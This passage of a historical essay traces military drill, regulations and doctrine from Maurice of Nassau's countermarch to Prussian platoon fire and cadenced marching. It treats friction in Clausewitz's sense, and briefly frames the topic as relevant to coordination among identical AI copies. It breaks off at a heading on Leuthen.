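# Drill, doctrine and standardization: attempts to make soldiers interchangeable, and what they suggest about identical AI copies

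## Friction in war and the idea of the interchangeable soldier

Since the 1590s armies have tried to make soldiers interchangeable, so that one man or unit could replace another without loss of performance. They began with drill, the repetition of prescribed movements on command. Over the next four centuries they added printed regulations, a common doctrine for officers, systems for replacing casualties one by one, and written procedures for routine tasks. All of these measures responded to a practical problem. People who have to act together get in each other's way, partly because they differ in skill, nerve and how they interpret orders. Does making them alike solve the problem?

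The answer is of some interest outside military history because some writers on artificial intelligence expect identical copies of one AI system to work together without such losses, and armies have spent centuries seeking a similar result from people. The test is only partial, since soldiers who drill alike still have their own fears and loyalties, whereas copies share a single trained model and differ mainly in the instructions and observations each has received.

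### Clausewitz's traveller and his battalion

The difficulty is usually called friction. The term comes from *On War*, by Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian officer who served in the wars against Napoleon. He left the book unfinished, and his widow published it after his death. Clausewitz used the word for whatever separates real war from war on paper: "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult" (trans. J. J. Graham, 1873).

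Clausewitz illustrates friction with an example from ordinary travel. Towards evening, a traveller expects to cover the last two stages of his day's journey easily. They are four or five leagues on a high road, with horses that he hires and changes at stations along the way. At the second-to-last station he finds no horses, or bad ones. The country turns hilly, the roads are poor, night falls, and in the end he is glad to reach the next station and its miserable lodging. Nobody has blundered and no single mishap is serious, but together they make him late.

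In *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction*, the former US Marine Corps officer Garard (2023) retells the story with an airline passenger. The incoming aircraft is late, parks at a different gate and then needs maintenance. The delays push the crew past the limit on their working hours, so the airline cancels the flight. Garard uses the example to argue that friction is a condition in which people act, not a weapon they can use against an enemy. Air travel also runs on common procedures, and in this example a standard rule about crew hours turned a long delay into a cancellation.

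Clausewitz thought that a battalion remains a collection of individuals, and that the least important of them can cause a delay or throw a movement into disorder. In the later translation by Michael Howard and Peter Paret, which the Dupuy Institute quotes, every one of them "retains his potential of friction". He thought an army looks easy to manage because, in theory, discipline binds the men of each battalion into a single piece, the commander answers for the execution of his orders, and the battalion turns like a beam on an iron pin. He had in mind battalions that already drilled hard, so he evidently did not believe that drill had stopped their men from being individuals.

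Clausewitz thought danger and bodily exertion make friction worse, and ranked them as perhaps its greatest causes. Friction occurs throughout an army, so chance accidents can happen anywhere, whereas a machine has friction only at a few points that an engineer can oil. Fog can hide the enemy, keep a battery from firing at the right moment, or stop a report from reaching the general. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one and leave the cavalry stuck in heavy ground. He compared action in war to walking in water, where even the most natural movement is hard to do well.

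Clausewitz first used the idea of friction to describe people, though, and only later the weather. Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, dates his first known use of the word to a letter he wrote to his future wife on 29 September 1806, less than three weeks before France beat Prussia at Jena and Auerstedt. The Prussian army then had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff, and Clausewitz complained that constant friction with other men's opinions was paralysing his teacher, Gerhard von Scharnhorst. Frederick the Great had built this army, and it was famous for its drill, but training the ranks to move uniformly had not made the generals agree.

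Clausewitz kept adding to his concept of friction for more than twenty years. Watts lists eight sources of it, drawn from *On War* as a whole: danger; exertion; uncertain information; resistance inside one's own forces, which he calls friction in the narrow sense; chance; physical and political limits on the use of force; the unpredictability of dealing with an enemy; and mismatches between ends and means. Uniformity acts most directly on the resistance inside one's own forces. It may help somewhat with information, since a commander who knows how his own units behave faces fewer unknowns, and practised habits may hold up better than improvised ones under fear and fatigue. It cannot prevent chance events such as bad weather or correct a badly chosen war aim. It could even do harm, because an enemy can learn a fixed routine too.

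### Drill, regulation, doctrine and procedure

Four terms need fixing before the history starts, because armies themselves have not always kept them apart.

Drill is repeated practice of prescribed movements on command, until men perform them alike and almost without thought. In the eighteenth century, a regulation was the official text that fixed those movements, along with the commands and formations an army had to use. According to the Department of the Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019), US Army regulations now deal with administration and doctrine deals with operations in the field, but before 1939 the army published its doctrine in drill manuals and field service regulations.

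Doctrine is an army's shared, taught view of how to fight, which guides decisions without prescribing each movement. The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre's *Army doctrine primer*, a British publication since withdrawn, defines it briefly as beliefs or principles "held and taught". Teaching alone is not enough, because a principle won't guide officers who don't believe it. The American definition adds that doctrine is authoritative but requires judgement in its application, and the Department of the Army warns that doctrine becomes a straitjacket when officers apply it blindly.

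A standard operating procedure is a written routine for a recurring task, to be carried out the same way by whoever is on duty. Under the strict American wording, soldiers complete the steps in a set order, at all times, regardless of circumstances. The primer's example is the nine-line message that requests a medical evacuation. The Department of the Army's *Army Tactical Standard Operating Procedures* (2011) uses a looser definition, which covers features of operations that lend themselves to a standard procedure "without loss of effectiveness" and lets a commander order otherwise. The effectiveness condition limits procedures to work that recurs in much the same form, and somebody has to judge beforehand which work that is.

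### Movements, judgement and persons

Interchangeability can concern movements, judgement or persons, and success with one of them does not bring the others along.

When movements are uniform, a man who has learned the drill can step into any file and load, turn and march as his neighbours do, and an observer can see whether he does. Uniform judgement is harder to see. It means that two officers who have never met will reach compatible decisions when they face the same situation. Their decisions can differ, as when one holds his ground while the other works round a flank, provided that each could have guessed what the other would do.

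The interchangeability of soldiers is largely an administrative matter. The army classifies soldiers by job, such as rifleman or signaller, and sends whichever one is available. This can fill every post and still cause problems in the platoon, because it doesn't account for cohesion, the bonds among particular people that keep them working and fighting together.

The aims can also compete for time, because officers do not practise making decisions while their battalion does mechanical exercises. Clausewitz wanted peacetime exercises to include some of the causes of friction, so that leaders would have to use their judgement and even their resolution. He thought this training gave an army a real advantage over armies that stuck to routine.

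### How uniformity could reduce friction

When the commanders of two neighboring units know how the other will react to a given event, neither has to ask, which prevents some messages and misunderstandings. The Department of the Army expects units with a common approach to "self-synchronize", or coordinate with one another without detailed instructions from above. Its example is a change in the main effort, the part of an operation that has first call on support. Subordinates who know the doctrine know that artillery fire and supplies will shift as well, so the commander does not have to specify it.

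Common terms also make orders shorter. "Zone reconnaissance" stands for a whole set of tasks, and an officer who goes to arrange a "passage of lines", in which one unit moves through another's position, already knows what he has to settle. A short order takes less time to write and leaves less for a tired soldier to misread. But soldiers must first learn the terms in training, and must learn again whenever the doctrine changes. The Department of the Army expects that the force will need one to three years to fully understand a major change, and that the change will often take up to five years to spread throughout it. In the meantime, two units may use the same word for different things.

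Standardization also helps an army replace its losses, because when all units work alike, a soldier from one can fill a gap in another. The Department of the Army lists reducing the harm from "personnel turbulence", the movement of soldiers between units, among the aims of standardization. It expects a reassigned soldier to settle in more quickly if his new unit uses familiar procedures, though he will still have to get to know the people there.

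Practised action is also faster because it skips a decision. Infantry platoons rehearse set responses to common situations, such as an ambush, so that they can move before anyone deliberates. Written procedures save time less dramatically, by preventing omissions. According to the 2011 manual, they lead to fewer errors, fewer missed steps and quicker completion. Clausewitz had mixed views on fixed methods, but he granted that constant repetition reduces friction and makes the military machine move more easily.

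Most of these benefits are, so far, only expectations. The Department of the Army describes what it hopes to get from its own publications but offers no measurements. It also acknowledges that units become predictable to the enemy if they always use the same approach, and lose effectiveness if they depend without thinking on outdated written procedures. Another drawback is correlated error, in which many people make the same mistake together. If one officer in fifty misreads a situation, his neighbours may well correct for his mistake, but if all fifty have learned the same rule and it is wrong for that day, they all go wrong. An army can fail to notice this problem for years if the rule happens to suit the wars it is fighting.

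### What would count as evidence

The simplest test is to compare how troops perform on the drill ground with how the same troops perform under fire. Clausewitz thought only an army's habituation to war could reduce friction, and he called peacetime manoeuvres a weak substitute for it. He wrote that a novice in war sees only pitch darkness where an experienced soldier has begun to make out shapes. On that view, a high rate of fire or a perfectly straight line on parade is poor evidence of how troops will perform in battle. It is more useful to measure how much of that performance they keep up under fire, but armies have recorded parades much more carefully than battles.

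A historian can also compare one army before and after a reform, but reformers seldom change one thing at a time. In the later 1790s Scharnhorst, then still a Hanoverian officer, proposed better education for officers, promotion to lieutenant by examination, more artillery, new infantry tactics, a permanent general staff, divisions that combined all arms, and conscription. Hanover turned him down. Had it accepted the whole programme and then fought better, nobody could have separated the effect of the new tactics from that of the examinations.

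Comparisons between armies that differ in uniformity run into the same problem on a larger scale. From 1793 the armies of revolutionary France, many of them hastily trained, held their own against the professional soldiers of the European monarchies and often beat them. Scharnhorst, who had fought against the French, published an explanation in 1797 that Watts summarizes. The French had the better strategic position, larger numbers, a unified political and military command, and a stronger incentive to fight. Their organization and tactics were also more effective, and the revolution had mobilized their society for war. Watts adds that their artillery was second to none. Because leadership, numbers, weapons and motivation all favoured the less drilled side, its victories don't show that drill was worthless, or how much it helped the other side. The same four confounders can just as easily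 make uniformity look more effective than it was, as when a well-drilled army wins under an exceptional commander and the drill gets the credit.

Victory is a poor measure for another reason. Watts argues that the balance of friction between two opponents matters more than the absolute amount on either side, so an army may greatly reduce its own friction and still lose to one that has improved faster. Better evidence is how often orders arrived late, battalions lost their way, or volleys became disorganized after the first few rounds. The count has to include problems that became more common as well as those that became rarer. Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, argues that new sensors, networks and computing appear to reduce some aspects of friction while amplifying others, and a new drill book or procedure could easily do the same.

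## The Dutch invention of modern drill, 1590s to 1630s

Modern drill began in the army of the Dutch Republic, the league of northern Netherlands provinces that had rebelled against the king of Spain. Two cousins led the work. Maurice of Nassau (1567–1625) commanded the Republic's troops, and William Louis of Nassau (1560–1620) governed the province of Friesland. They wanted to keep up steady fire with guns that were very slow to load.

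An infantryman of the 1590s carried a matchlock, a gun fired by lowering a smouldering cord onto the priming powder. He had to load it with loose powder and a ball while keeping the lit cord away from the powder. The University of Oregon lecture notes *Was there a Military Revolution in Sixteenth- and Seventeenth-Century* put an expert's rate at one shot every two minutes. A trotting horse covers about 400 metres in that time.

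Soldiers who all fired at once risked meeting the enemy with empty guns, and musket butts and cheap swords did little against pikes and lances. When more than two or three ranks fired together, the men also tended to shoot, deafen or set fire to one another, according to Book and Sword's *Aelian and Fire by Countermarch* (2018).

### The letter of December 1594

The cousins looked for a solution in ancient books. Both had studied at Leiden under Justus Lipsius, a classical scholar who urged modern infantry to copy the Romans by forming smaller units, practising with their weapons in unison and marching in step. William Louis began using ancient methods to train his regiment in 1590. His secretary recorded that the first attempts went badly and that many people found them strange and ridiculous.

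According to the historian Geoffrey Parker's *From the House of Orange to the House of Bush* (2003), Maurice showed his cousin William Louis some exercises of his own in October 1594. William Louis was not impressed, and tactfully recommended the commands and manoeuvres of Aelian, who wrote on tactics under the Roman Empire. Maurice asked for details. In a letter dated 8 December, William Louis translated 34 of Aelian's terms and explained how ancient infantry had thrown javelins one rank at a time. On the last page he adapted the method to firearms.

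A rank is a row of men standing side by side, and a file is a column of men standing one behind another. The manoeuvre, called the countermarch, goes as follows:

1. The men of the first rank fire together, then walk to the rear between the files and begin to reload.
2. The second rank steps forward, or stays where it is, fires together and walks to the rear in its turn.
3. The third rank and all those behind it do the same.
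4. Before the last ranks have fired, the first has finished loading, and the cycle starts again.

William Louis drew a diagram with dots to mark the path of the retiring men. He asked that if Maurice had to laugh, he do it indoors among friends. He also wanted to keep the method secret from Sir Francis Vere, who commanded the English troops in Dutch service, in case Vere copied it. Eight months later, Maurice drilled Vere's English troops.

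Other soldiers had similar ideas before the Dutch. Parker credits the Japanese warlord Oda Nobunaga with firing by ranks at Nagashino in 1575. In 1586, the Spanish veteran Martín de Eguiluz recommended small files of musketeers who would keep up a constant fire in skirmishes. Book and Sword also points to research on Chinese and Ottoman volley fire, and concludes that no single person invented it. The main Dutch contribution was probably the system they built around volley fire, with fixed commands, regular practice, standard guns and a printed manual.

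### The arithmetic of the countermarch

If the ranks take equal turns, the interval between volleys is the time a man needs to walk back, reload and be ready again, divided by the number of ranks. If he needs 60 seconds, ten ranks can fire a volley every 6 seconds, and six ranks can fire one every 10. If he needs two minutes, ten ranks can fire one every 12 seconds.

The method doesn't make anyone load faster. A hundred men in ten ranks still fire a hundred shots a minute, but in ten volleys of ten, six seconds apart. A trotting horse covers only about 20 metres between volleys. At this maximum rate, every rank fires as soon as it has loaded, so no loaded men are held in reserve. A commander who wants half his men loaded at any moment has to halve the rate, to one volley every 12 seconds.

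Adding ranks helps only up to a point. Parrott (1985), in *Strategy and Tactics in the Thirty Years' War*, notes that men in a very deep formation get in each other's way, or the first rank finishes reloading long before its next turn. If each rank needs 6 seconds to step up, aim, fire and clear the front, ten ranks are enough for a loading time of 60 seconds, and an eleventh would only add waiting.

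The calculation also assumes that every man takes the same time. If one man needs 80 seconds, his officer can either wait for him, which stretches every interval from 6 seconds to 8 for the whole body, or give the order anyway and accept a gap in the volley. A man who stops in the lane between the files to finish loading, or who turns the wrong way, does more harm, because he blocks those who come after him and his whole file loses its order. If each man spoils one loading in a hundred, independently of the rest, at least one man in a body of a hundred will spoil a loading in about 63 per cent of cycles.

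This is friction in Clausewitz's sense, and English troops in Ireland suffered from it soon after the rebellion of 1641 broke out. Parker quotes an account of raw soldiers under young officers in their first action. An officer gave the word "Countermarche" at the wrong moment, and the enemy attacked while the men hesitated, unsure which way to face. The musketeers threw away their weapons and fled.

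### Numbered postures

The Dutch tried to prevent such failures through practice. On 9 August 1595, in camp in the Rhineland, Maurice took out a third of his army, about 2,000 men, and had them turn, wheel, break up and re-form to get them used to keeping their ranks and files. After that the troops exercised daily. A few years later new recruits were practising two or three times a week, and Maurice personally corrected captains who gave the wrong instructions. According to van Zanten's *Nederland had ooit het beste leger van Europa!* (2004), the army included English, Scottish, French and German companies, and the early trials showed that it needed a single language of command.

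Loading had to be drilled too. Between about 1596 and 1598, William Louis's brother John of Nassau made or commissioned drawings that broke the handling of each weapon into separate positions. In 1607 Maurice authorized the engraver Jacob de Gheyn to publish a manual based on them. The English edition, de Gheyn's *The exercise of armes for caliures, muskettes, and pikes* (1608), has 117 plates, with 42 for the caliver, 43 for the musket and 32 for the pike. The caliver was a lighter gun than the musket, which weighed about 7 kilograms and had to be propped on a forked rest.

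Each posture had its own command. *3. Caliver Man. Drawing for the exercise of armes 1607*, a preparatory drawing at Royal Museums Greenwich, shows the third posture for the caliver. The command is "Unshoulder your Peece", and the soldier then holds the caliver up in his right hand. In the fourteenth posture, shown in *14. Caliver Man*, he takes the match out of the lock and holds it between his fingers. In the last, shown in *42. Caliver Man*, he guards the pan of priming powder and stands ready.

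Parker points out that only one of the caliver postures in the Dutch manual is the shot itself, whereas thirty of the thirty-two pictures in a Japanese gunnery manual of the same period show an individual marksman taking aim. Japanese instructors taught each man to shoot well, while the Dutch taught every man to load the same way so that an officer could replace one musketeer with another and keep the rhythm.

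The long sequence was for teaching. An order of 1616 reduced it to three commands for battle. The two front ranks made ready, presented their muskets and fired, and the other ranks followed until all had fired.

### Standard calibres and unequal companies

Soldiers drilled in uniform movements also needed bullets that fit their guns. De Jong's *Militaire hervormingen in het Staatse leger en de opbouw van het wapenbedrijf* (2003) describes how the States-General, the Republic's central assembly, fixed the calibres of the musket and the caliver in 1599. Musket balls had to weigh a twelfth of a pound, and the barrel had to be wide enough for balls of a tenth, which left room for the powder residue that built up with repeated firing. For the caliver the figures were a twenty-fourth and a twentieth. Maurice and William Louis sent the arms makers of Holland model guns to copy. A soldier who appeared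 at muster with a musket of the wrong calibre was fined two guilders, more than six days' pay even for the best-paid musketeers.

The order did not prescribe the guns' shape and dimensions in detail. De Jong explains that this would have required uniform mass production, which did not exist in the Republic around 1600. The army could also simplify by dropping a weapon, and in 1609 the States-General decided to abolish the caliver. In the 1640s, an English force in Ireland had trouble because its guns and ammunition lacked a common calibre. When the soldiers opened their barrels of musket balls, they found most of the balls a size too large and had to gnaw off the excess lead.

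Units were harder to standardize than guns. According to van Zanten, Maurice cut the infantry company from about 250 men to 100 but kept the same number of officers and sergeants so that they could supervise more closely. In battle he grouped companies into battalions of about 550 men, where other armies used bodies of 1,500 or more. But in de Jong's muster rolls, the average company in the Zeeland regiment had 118 men in 1607, 67 in 1615, during a truce, and 137 in 1621. The government changed the size of companies as the danger and the budget changed, so a general could hardly treat them as interchangeable.

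### Nieuwpoort, 2 July 1600

The new drill had its first large test near Nieuwpoort, on the Flemish coast, where a Spanish army surprised Maurice and forced him to fight on the beach and in the dunes. The Dutch won, and about 4,000 soldiers in the Spanish army died. No eyewitness whom Parker quotes describes a countermarch, though historians often treat the battle as proof that the new drill worked.

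Parker infers from two accounts that the Dutch countermarched. Mario Stivive, an Italian in the Spanish ranks, saw 4,000 Dutch musketeers in a single block and wrote of the great smoke from their muskets. Louis Gunther of Nassau, who led the Dutch cavalry, wrote of a hail of shots. Parker thinks so many men could have kept up steady fire only by countermarching. That is plausible but not certain, since men who each fire when ready also produce continuous fire, though it is less orderly. Vere, who commanded the vanguard, wrote that the Dutch had lost their expected advantage, "the apt and agile motions of our battalions", because of the ground. Parker replies that Vere was badly wounded early on and could not have seen everything.

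Drill was also only one cause of the victory. Stivive watched Dutch field guns kill fifteen or twenty Spanish horsemen with each round, after which the Dutch cavalry charged the exposed infantry. The victory achieved little. Most Spanish units withdrew in good order, Maurice abandoned the campaign, and William Louis later urged him to avoid battle except in extreme necessity, which he largely did. By van Zanten's count, Maurice took 43 fortresses and 55 smaller strongpoints in his career but fought only three field battles, and he won one of those, at Turnhout in 1597, mainly with cavalry. The army that developed the countermarch therefore had few chances to test it in battle.

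### Manuals, instructors and the Swedish army

The system still spread. De Gheyn's book soon appeared in Danish, French and German as well as Dutch and English, and in 1609 a Frankfurt printer published a cheap imitation with woodcuts. Brandenburg asked for two Dutch drillmasters in 1610, and other drillmasters went to train the militias of Saxony, Hesse-Kassel, the Palatinate and several more German states. In 1616 John of Nassau opened a military academy at Siegen, where young gentlemen took a six-month course that taught only the Dutch system.

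Gustavus Adolphus, king of Sweden, was the best-known adopter of the Dutch system, and he changed it considerably. He began with small units of the Dutch type, but Parrott argues that fighting in Poland taught him how fragile they were, and he joined three or four of them into a larger brigade. He also introduced the salvo, which Person describes in a popular history of volley fire. Six ranks closed up into three, the first knelt, and all fired together. Everyone then had to reload at once, which gave up the advantage of the countermarch, so the Swedes used the salvo mainly just before they charged. Later armies, including the Prussian, fired by platoon instead of by rank.

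### Did the drill transform warfare?

In the 1950s the British historian Michael Roberts argued that the Dutch and Swedish reforms had started a "military revolution". Parker revised the argument in 1976 by showing that the supposedly backward Spanish army was developing in much the same way. But he still counts volley fire, along with heavy artillery, bastioned fortresses and armed sailing ships, among the innovations that let fairly small European forces defeat much larger ones. Western states held 15 per cent of the world's land in 1450 and 35 per cent by 1800. Parker also argues that drill helped the small Dutch Republic hold off Spain, the greatest empire of its time.

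Neither argument isolates the effect of drill. Ships and fortresses contributed to the same expansion, and the Dutch were also lucky. In 1590 Philip II of Spain ordered his army in the Netherlands to intervene in the French civil war. Van Nimwegen points out in *Het Staatse leger en de militaire revolutie van de vroegmoderne tijd* (2003) that this made the cousins' conquests easier and let them experiment without much risk.

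Parrott, the most thorough sceptic, argues that the new tactics had little to do with who won the battles of the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648). Steady infantry ten ranks deep could replace its losses and stop almost any frontal attack, however well the attackers coordinated their fire. At Nördlingen in 1634, troops on the Swedish side assaulted one Spanish position fifteen times and failed. Victory usually went to the army whose cavalry won on the wings and then struck the enemy's infantry from the side or rear. The German Protestants who copied the small Dutch battalions lost every major battle until 1631, when the Swedes won at Breitenfeld. Even in that battle, the Swedes' Saxon allies, also drawn up in the Dutch manner, broke and ran.

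That record of defeat is weaker evidence than it looks. Parrott himself suggests that the German Protestants chose small units because they were short of veterans, and an army of beginners may lose whatever drill it uses. He prefers to explain victory by what Clausewitz called military spirit, the confidence of troops used to war and success. But historians judge whether an army had that spirit largely by how it fought, so the explanation is hard to test.

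In Parrott's account, regiments placed experienced soldiers at the front, middle and rear of each file, and the recruits between them took their positions from these men. He suggests that only states without such a core of veterans needed very elaborate drill instructions. If he is right, drill was a substitute for experience and would have helped new armies most and established ones rather little. This may be why historians who study different armies disagree about its value.

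Van Nimwegen accepts that constant drill and smaller formations made the Dutch army fight better between 1590 and 1600, but he finds no matching change in its organization. Captains ran their companies as private businesses and were responsible for training their own recruits. A company lost between a quarter and a third of its men every year, so much of the training had to start again each winter. Maurice's successor, Frederick Henry, kept reminding his officers to exercise their men daily, every other day or at least once a week.

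After the peace of 1648 the Republic discharged many of its troops and scattered the remaining companies over dozens of garrisons, and regiments no longer practised together. When Louis XIV's army crossed the Rhine in June 1672, about half the Dutch soldiers had served for less than a year. The French occupied Utrecht eleven days later.

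## How Prussian drill worked, 1713 to 1763

Prussia, a small kingdom in northern Germany, drilled its soldiers regularly in peacetime, a practice the Dutch Republic had let lapse. King Frederick William I, who reigned from 1713 to 1740, nearly bankrupted the country by enlarging the army. His cousin Prince Leopold of Anhalt-Dessau, a field marshal known as the Old Dessauer, trained the soldiers. Frederick II (the Great) inherited the army in 1740 and used it in three wars against Austria over the province of Silesia, the last of which was part of the Seven Years' War (1756–1763).

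Much of the system came from abroad. *The Duke of Marlborough in the Writings of Frederick the Great* (Storring, 2026) traces platoon fire, in which the parts of a battalion fire in turn, to the Dutch and Danish armies. The British adopted it during the wars against Louis XIV, when Prussian troops fought on the same side in Flanders. Frederick II wrote that the Prussian officers there had learned their trade from the Dutch.

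### The regulations

The infantry regulation of 1 March 1726, the *Reglement, Vor Die Königl. Preüßische Infanterie*, fills more than 600 pages in twelve parts. It prescribed how soldiers were to handle the musket, fire and change formation. It also covered field and garrison duties, the conduct of officers, pay and deductions, and how uniforms were to be made.

Frederick II's *Exerzierreglement für die Infanterie vom 13. Februar 1743* set out the drill of a company and a battalion. It gave the words of command for handling weapons, turning, marching and changing formation, and the duties of officers, drummers, fifers and flank men. A flank man stood where the others could see him and take their timing from him. The title page of a 1750 edition, the *Reglement vor die königl. preussische Infanterie*, lists almost the same subjects as the title page of the 1726 regulations, so the framework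 apparently changed little in a generation.

The king had few officials to make the regiments follow his thick rule book uniformly. Each regimental commander received a lump sum and ran his regiment much like a firm, with the captains as subcontractors (Hohrath 2022, *Das Militär im Siebenjährigen Krieg*, a lecture that appeared in English as Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *The military in the Seven Years' War*). Hohrath finds it astonishing that Prussian officers still followed the rules better than officers elsewhere. This may be partly because they were so alike. About 70 per cent came from the native nobility, and many spent decades in one regiment, often beside relatives and neighbours.

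Leopold also replaced the infantry's wooden ramrods with iron ones, which were heavier and did not snap, so the men could load faster. He reduced the formation from four ranks to three, which could all fire together if the front rank knelt. This also lengthened the line, so that 720 men formed a front of 240 files instead of 180.

### Cantons and the training year

Prussian regiments had long competed for recruits and often took them by force. When Frederick William forbade forced recruiting in 1721, colonels had to hire more men abroad, which was expensive. To save money, they sent their native soldiers home on long leave after basic training. They also entered boys on their rolls so no other regiment could take them later.

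In 1733 the king turned these habits into a system. Three orders divided most of the country into cantons, districts of about 5,000 households on average, and gave each regiment one canton to recruit from. The regiment enrolled the boys who lived there and called some of them up as adults. The state exempted groups it considered economically valuable. In peacetime, according to Hohrath, regiments took only men at least 1.72 metres tall, well above the average, and preferred 1.80 metres. Height mattered for drill because a short man had trouble loading a long musket quickly.

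A trained cantonist, as these conscripts were called, lived at home as a farmer or craftsman and returned to the garrison once a year for several weeks of drill. While the cantonists were away, the "foreigners" mounted guard. These were volunteers on contract, mostly from neighbouring German territories, though some were Prussian subjects from the exempt groups. Drill and guard duty took up only part of their time and their pay hardly covered their living costs, so they also worked in the town.

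Recruits first had to learn to stand upright and keep a complicated uniform clean. Under the regulations Hohrath quotes, instructors had to give a man the air of a soldier, "so that the farmer comes out". Training built up to the general reviews, where the king inspected his regiments. From 1749, every regiment sent its carpenters to an artillery depot for some time before the reviews to learn to serve the light guns that accompanied each battalion. In Silesia, even the pioneer regiment, whose wartime work was building and digging, took its place in the line and performed the whole infantry exercise.

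The cantons also gave regiments ties that no drill book could create, because men from the same district, and often from the same village or family, served side by side. Hohrath counts these ties among the main sources of the army's resilience, though he leaves open whether the cantonists or the long-serving professionals formed its core. Either way, the most uniform army in Europe standardized its men's movements but kept neighbours together, so it did not treat the men themselves as interchangeable.

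Frederick II wrote *General Principles of War* in 1748 and issued it to his generals as a confidential instruction in 1753. In it, he responded to generals who thought the loss of one man made no difference. He wrote that this might be true of other armies but not of his, because a Prussian soldier had drilled for two years to acquire his skills. Drill let any trained man take another's place in the line, but it made trained men harder to replace from outside the army.

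Sergeants caned soldiers at drill, and men who committed serious offences ran the gauntlet between two rows of comrades who beat them with rods. But Hohrath argues that no army could have run on coercion alone, and that the severe penalties for desertion fell on an unlucky few. When too many men ran away, the king issued a general pardon. Soldiers also had their own idea of their contract with the army, and if food or pay did not arrive, units might refuse to go on or desert in large numbers.

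Desertion caused Frederick enough trouble that he set out fourteen measures against it. He told his generals not to camp near large forests unless they had to and to march at night only for compelling reasons, which restricted where and when the army could move. When the infantry passed through woods, they were to send hussars (light cavalry) alongside it. Officers had to lead the men in formation even to fetch straw and water. Generals were also to supply meat, bread and brandy, and to find out whether a captain was embezzling his men's pay.

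The training also left Prussia with no light infantry before the Seven Years' War. Light infantry fight in loose order and largely on their own initiative. Austria had many such troops from its frontier with the Ottoman Empire, and they raided Prussian supply lines. Prussia hastily raised free battalions of adventurers and deserters to oppose them, but these were often unreliable.

### Loading and platoon fire

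The Prussian infantryman carried a flintlock, in which a flint strikes steel and throws sparks onto the priming powder. Without a burning cord in his hand, he could stand closer to his neighbours than Maurice's musketeers had. His powder and ball came ready in a paper cartridge. In outline, he loaded as follows:

1. He set the lock at half-cock, its safe position, took a cartridge from his pouch and bit it open.
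2. He poured a little powder into the pan and closed it.
3. He lowered the butt, poured the rest of the powder down the barrel and pushed in the ball and paper.
4. He drew the ramrod, drove the charge home and put the ramrod back under the barrel.
5. He raised the musket, cocked it fully, levelled it and fired on command.

A Prussian regiment had about 1,500 soldiers, usually in two battalions. A battalion in three ranks formed a line about 200 metres long, which its officers divided into eight platoons, each with roughly 90 men and a front of about 25 metres. The men reloaded in place, so the line did not need open lanes like those of the Dutch countermarch.

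If eight platoons each need 20 seconds to load and fire, and they take equal turns, one of them fires every 2.5 seconds. If they fire in order from right to left, numbered 1 to 8, two neighbours fire 2.5 seconds apart, and then their part of the line is silent for 17.5 seconds. Person describes the Prussian method as alternate firings by odd and even platoons. In the order 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 4, 6, 8, the longest pause between volleys from any two neighbours falls to 12.5 seconds.

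Prussian commanders also had strict orders to keep half the platoons loaded, according to an American militia officer whom Person cites. As with the countermarch, this reserve halved each man's rate of fire, here from three shots a minute to one and a half.

The system was also demanding for platoon officers. An officer had to order his men to make ready, present and fire, which takes longer than 2.5 seconds, so the commands of different platoons overlapped and every soldier had to pick out the right voice. The regulations therefore required absolute silence in the ranks. Firing while advancing was even harder, because the platoons had to step forward, halt, fire and reload without losing the line. Enthusiasts said that 2,000 Prussians could fire 10,000 shots in a minute, but Kabinettskriege (2018), a military history blog, finds that the Prussians themselves worried constantly about failing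 to perfect platoon fire.

Frederick's first battle, at Mollwitz in Silesia on 10 April 1741, established the Prussian infantry's reputation. The Austrians routed his cavalry, and he left the field expecting defeat. In his absence, Field Marshal Kurt von Schwerin advanced with the infantry, whose volleys the Austrians could not match, and won. But the Prussians also had more men (21,600 against at most 19,000) and more guns (58 against 19), and they still lost slightly more men than the Austrians did.

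### The cadenced step

In cadenced marching, all the men put down the same foot at the same moment, at a fixed rate. According to Weapons and Warfare, a history website, Leopold introduced it in the 1730s. The style of the step was older, since the 1726 regulation, quoted by the Army Heritage Center Foundation, required soldiers to lift their feet partway with stiff knees and not to stamp. History Carper (1982) gives the Prussian norm as 75 steps a minute, against 60 in the English drill.

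Marching at the same rate does not by itself keep a line straight, because paces can differ in length. Suppose two battalions advance side by side at exactly 75 paces a minute, one with paces of 70 centimetres and the other with paces of 72, a difference too small for anyone watching to notice in a single pace. After 400 paces, or 5 minutes and 20 seconds, the first has covered 280 metres and the second 288. The line now has an 8-metre break, where an enemy can fire into the exposed side of the leading battalion. To close it, the leading battalion has to halt for about 9 seconds, perhaps under fire, while the other catches up.

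An error in the rate adds up in the same way. If one battalion takes 76 paces a minute and the other 75, with each pace 70 centimetres long, they are nearly 4 metres apart after the same time. Drill sergeants therefore had to teach the same length and timing of pace in garrisons that were days of travel apart.

Equal steps mattered even more in column, the formation in which an army marched to its place in the line. One method was to march the platoons one behind another, a platoon's width apart. On command, each platoon swung through a quarter circle like a door, so that together they formed a continuous line facing at right angles to the march. In a platoon 25 metres wide, the outermost man would walk about 39 metres, in about 45 seconds at the Prussian pace. Because all the platoons swung at once, a long column took no more time than a short one.

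This works only if the distances are right. If each of a hundred platoons follows one metre too far behind the one in front, the line has a gap at every join and is about 100 metres too long. If each follows a metre too close, the platoons have no room to swing into place. Officers can correct the distances before giving the order, but by then the enemy may be moving too. Cadence also let men march close behind one another, since each man lifted his foot at the same moment as the man in front.

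### The oblique order

An army drawn up in line is strong to its front and weak at its ends, where only a few men can fire at an enemy beside them. In the oblique order, a general attacks one end of the enemy's line with most of his troops and holds the rest back, near enough to keep the other end occupied. A smaller army can then outnumber its opponent at the point of attack. But the attackers usually have to march across the enemy's front to get there, and an enemy who sees them in time can turn to face them.

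Storring notes that Frederick strongly preferred such movements. In his poem *The Art of War*, Frederick contrasted them with "regular affairs", the obstinate and bloody battles in which one side broke through the other's centre.

The *General Principles* explain why Frederick II thought his army could do it. He wrote that his troops formed line of battle so quickly that an enemy could almost never catch them unprepared, and that they could swing round to attack a flank almost instantly. Everyone was ready half an hour early, and nobody talked. Prussian generals were only following the rules when they did things other nations would call audacious. Frederick considered 75,000 men enough to face 100,000, and boasted that "with such troops one could conquer the whole world", if victories did not damage them as much as they damaged the enemy.

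He was writing to encourage his generals, so the passage is better evidence of what he planned to attempt than of what his troops could do. He was less confident that the training would last. He wrote that most people in an army were negligent, and that the whole "artful and perfect machine" would soon fall into disorder if the general stopped supervising it. He also warned that an inept general could waste every advantage the troops gave him.

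### Leuthen, 5 December 1757

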